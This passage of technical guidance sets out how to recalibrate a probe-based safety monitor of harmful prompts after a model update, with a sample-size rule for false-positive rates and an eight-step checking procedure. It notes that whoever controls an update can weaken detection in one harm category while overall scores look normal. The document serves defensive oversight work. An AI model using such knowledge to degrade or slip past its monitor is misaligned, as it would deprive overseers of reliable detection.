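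The operator also needs enough benign prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number needed to measure an FPR of p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence:

n ≈ 4 / (r² p)

Estimating an FPR of 1% takes 1,600 prompts for a relative error of 50%, 6,400 for 25% and 40,000 for 10%. A few thousand prompts are therefore enough to detect a doubling, but not to confirm that the FPR is 1.0% rather than 1.1%.

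The following order puts the cheap checks first and avoids setting a threshold that a later repair would make obsolete.

1. Before the update, store the benign calibration prompts themselves, since old scores alone can't be recomputed. Keep a second benign set for testing, and labelled harmful prompts from every category the monitor covers. Protect all of them from changes.
2. Before releasing the new model, score these prompts with it, using the production template, layer and pooling rule. Count the benign prompts above the old threshold, and add the estimated ratio if there are only a few hundred.
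3. Compare AUROC and the TPR with their old values, separately for each category of harm. Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update can lower detection in one category while overall AUROC and the benign scores look normal. Labelled prompts from that category exposed the change.
4. If AUROC or the TPR at a fixed FPR has fallen, plot the new scores against the old ones. A line with the same slope but a different height indicates a shift, which a new threshold can correct. A flatter line with more scatter indicates a weaker signal, and the probe needs realignment or retraining.
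5. Set the threshold again on the benign calibration prompts, after any work on the probe.
6. Measure the FPR and TPR at the new threshold on the separate test sets. If several alarms use the same score, Berlin's method refits the whole relation between score and FPR at each release, so that a given score keeps its meaning. In a test on credit-card fraud, it gave an FPR of 1.02% for a target of 1%.
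7. Repeat the measurement on benign and harmful examples of long documents, agent runs and jailbreaks, counting alarms per document or run, and set separate thresholds where the FPR is too far off.
8. Release the model and its threshold together, and have people review a sample of the first alarms, along with some traffic that raised none.
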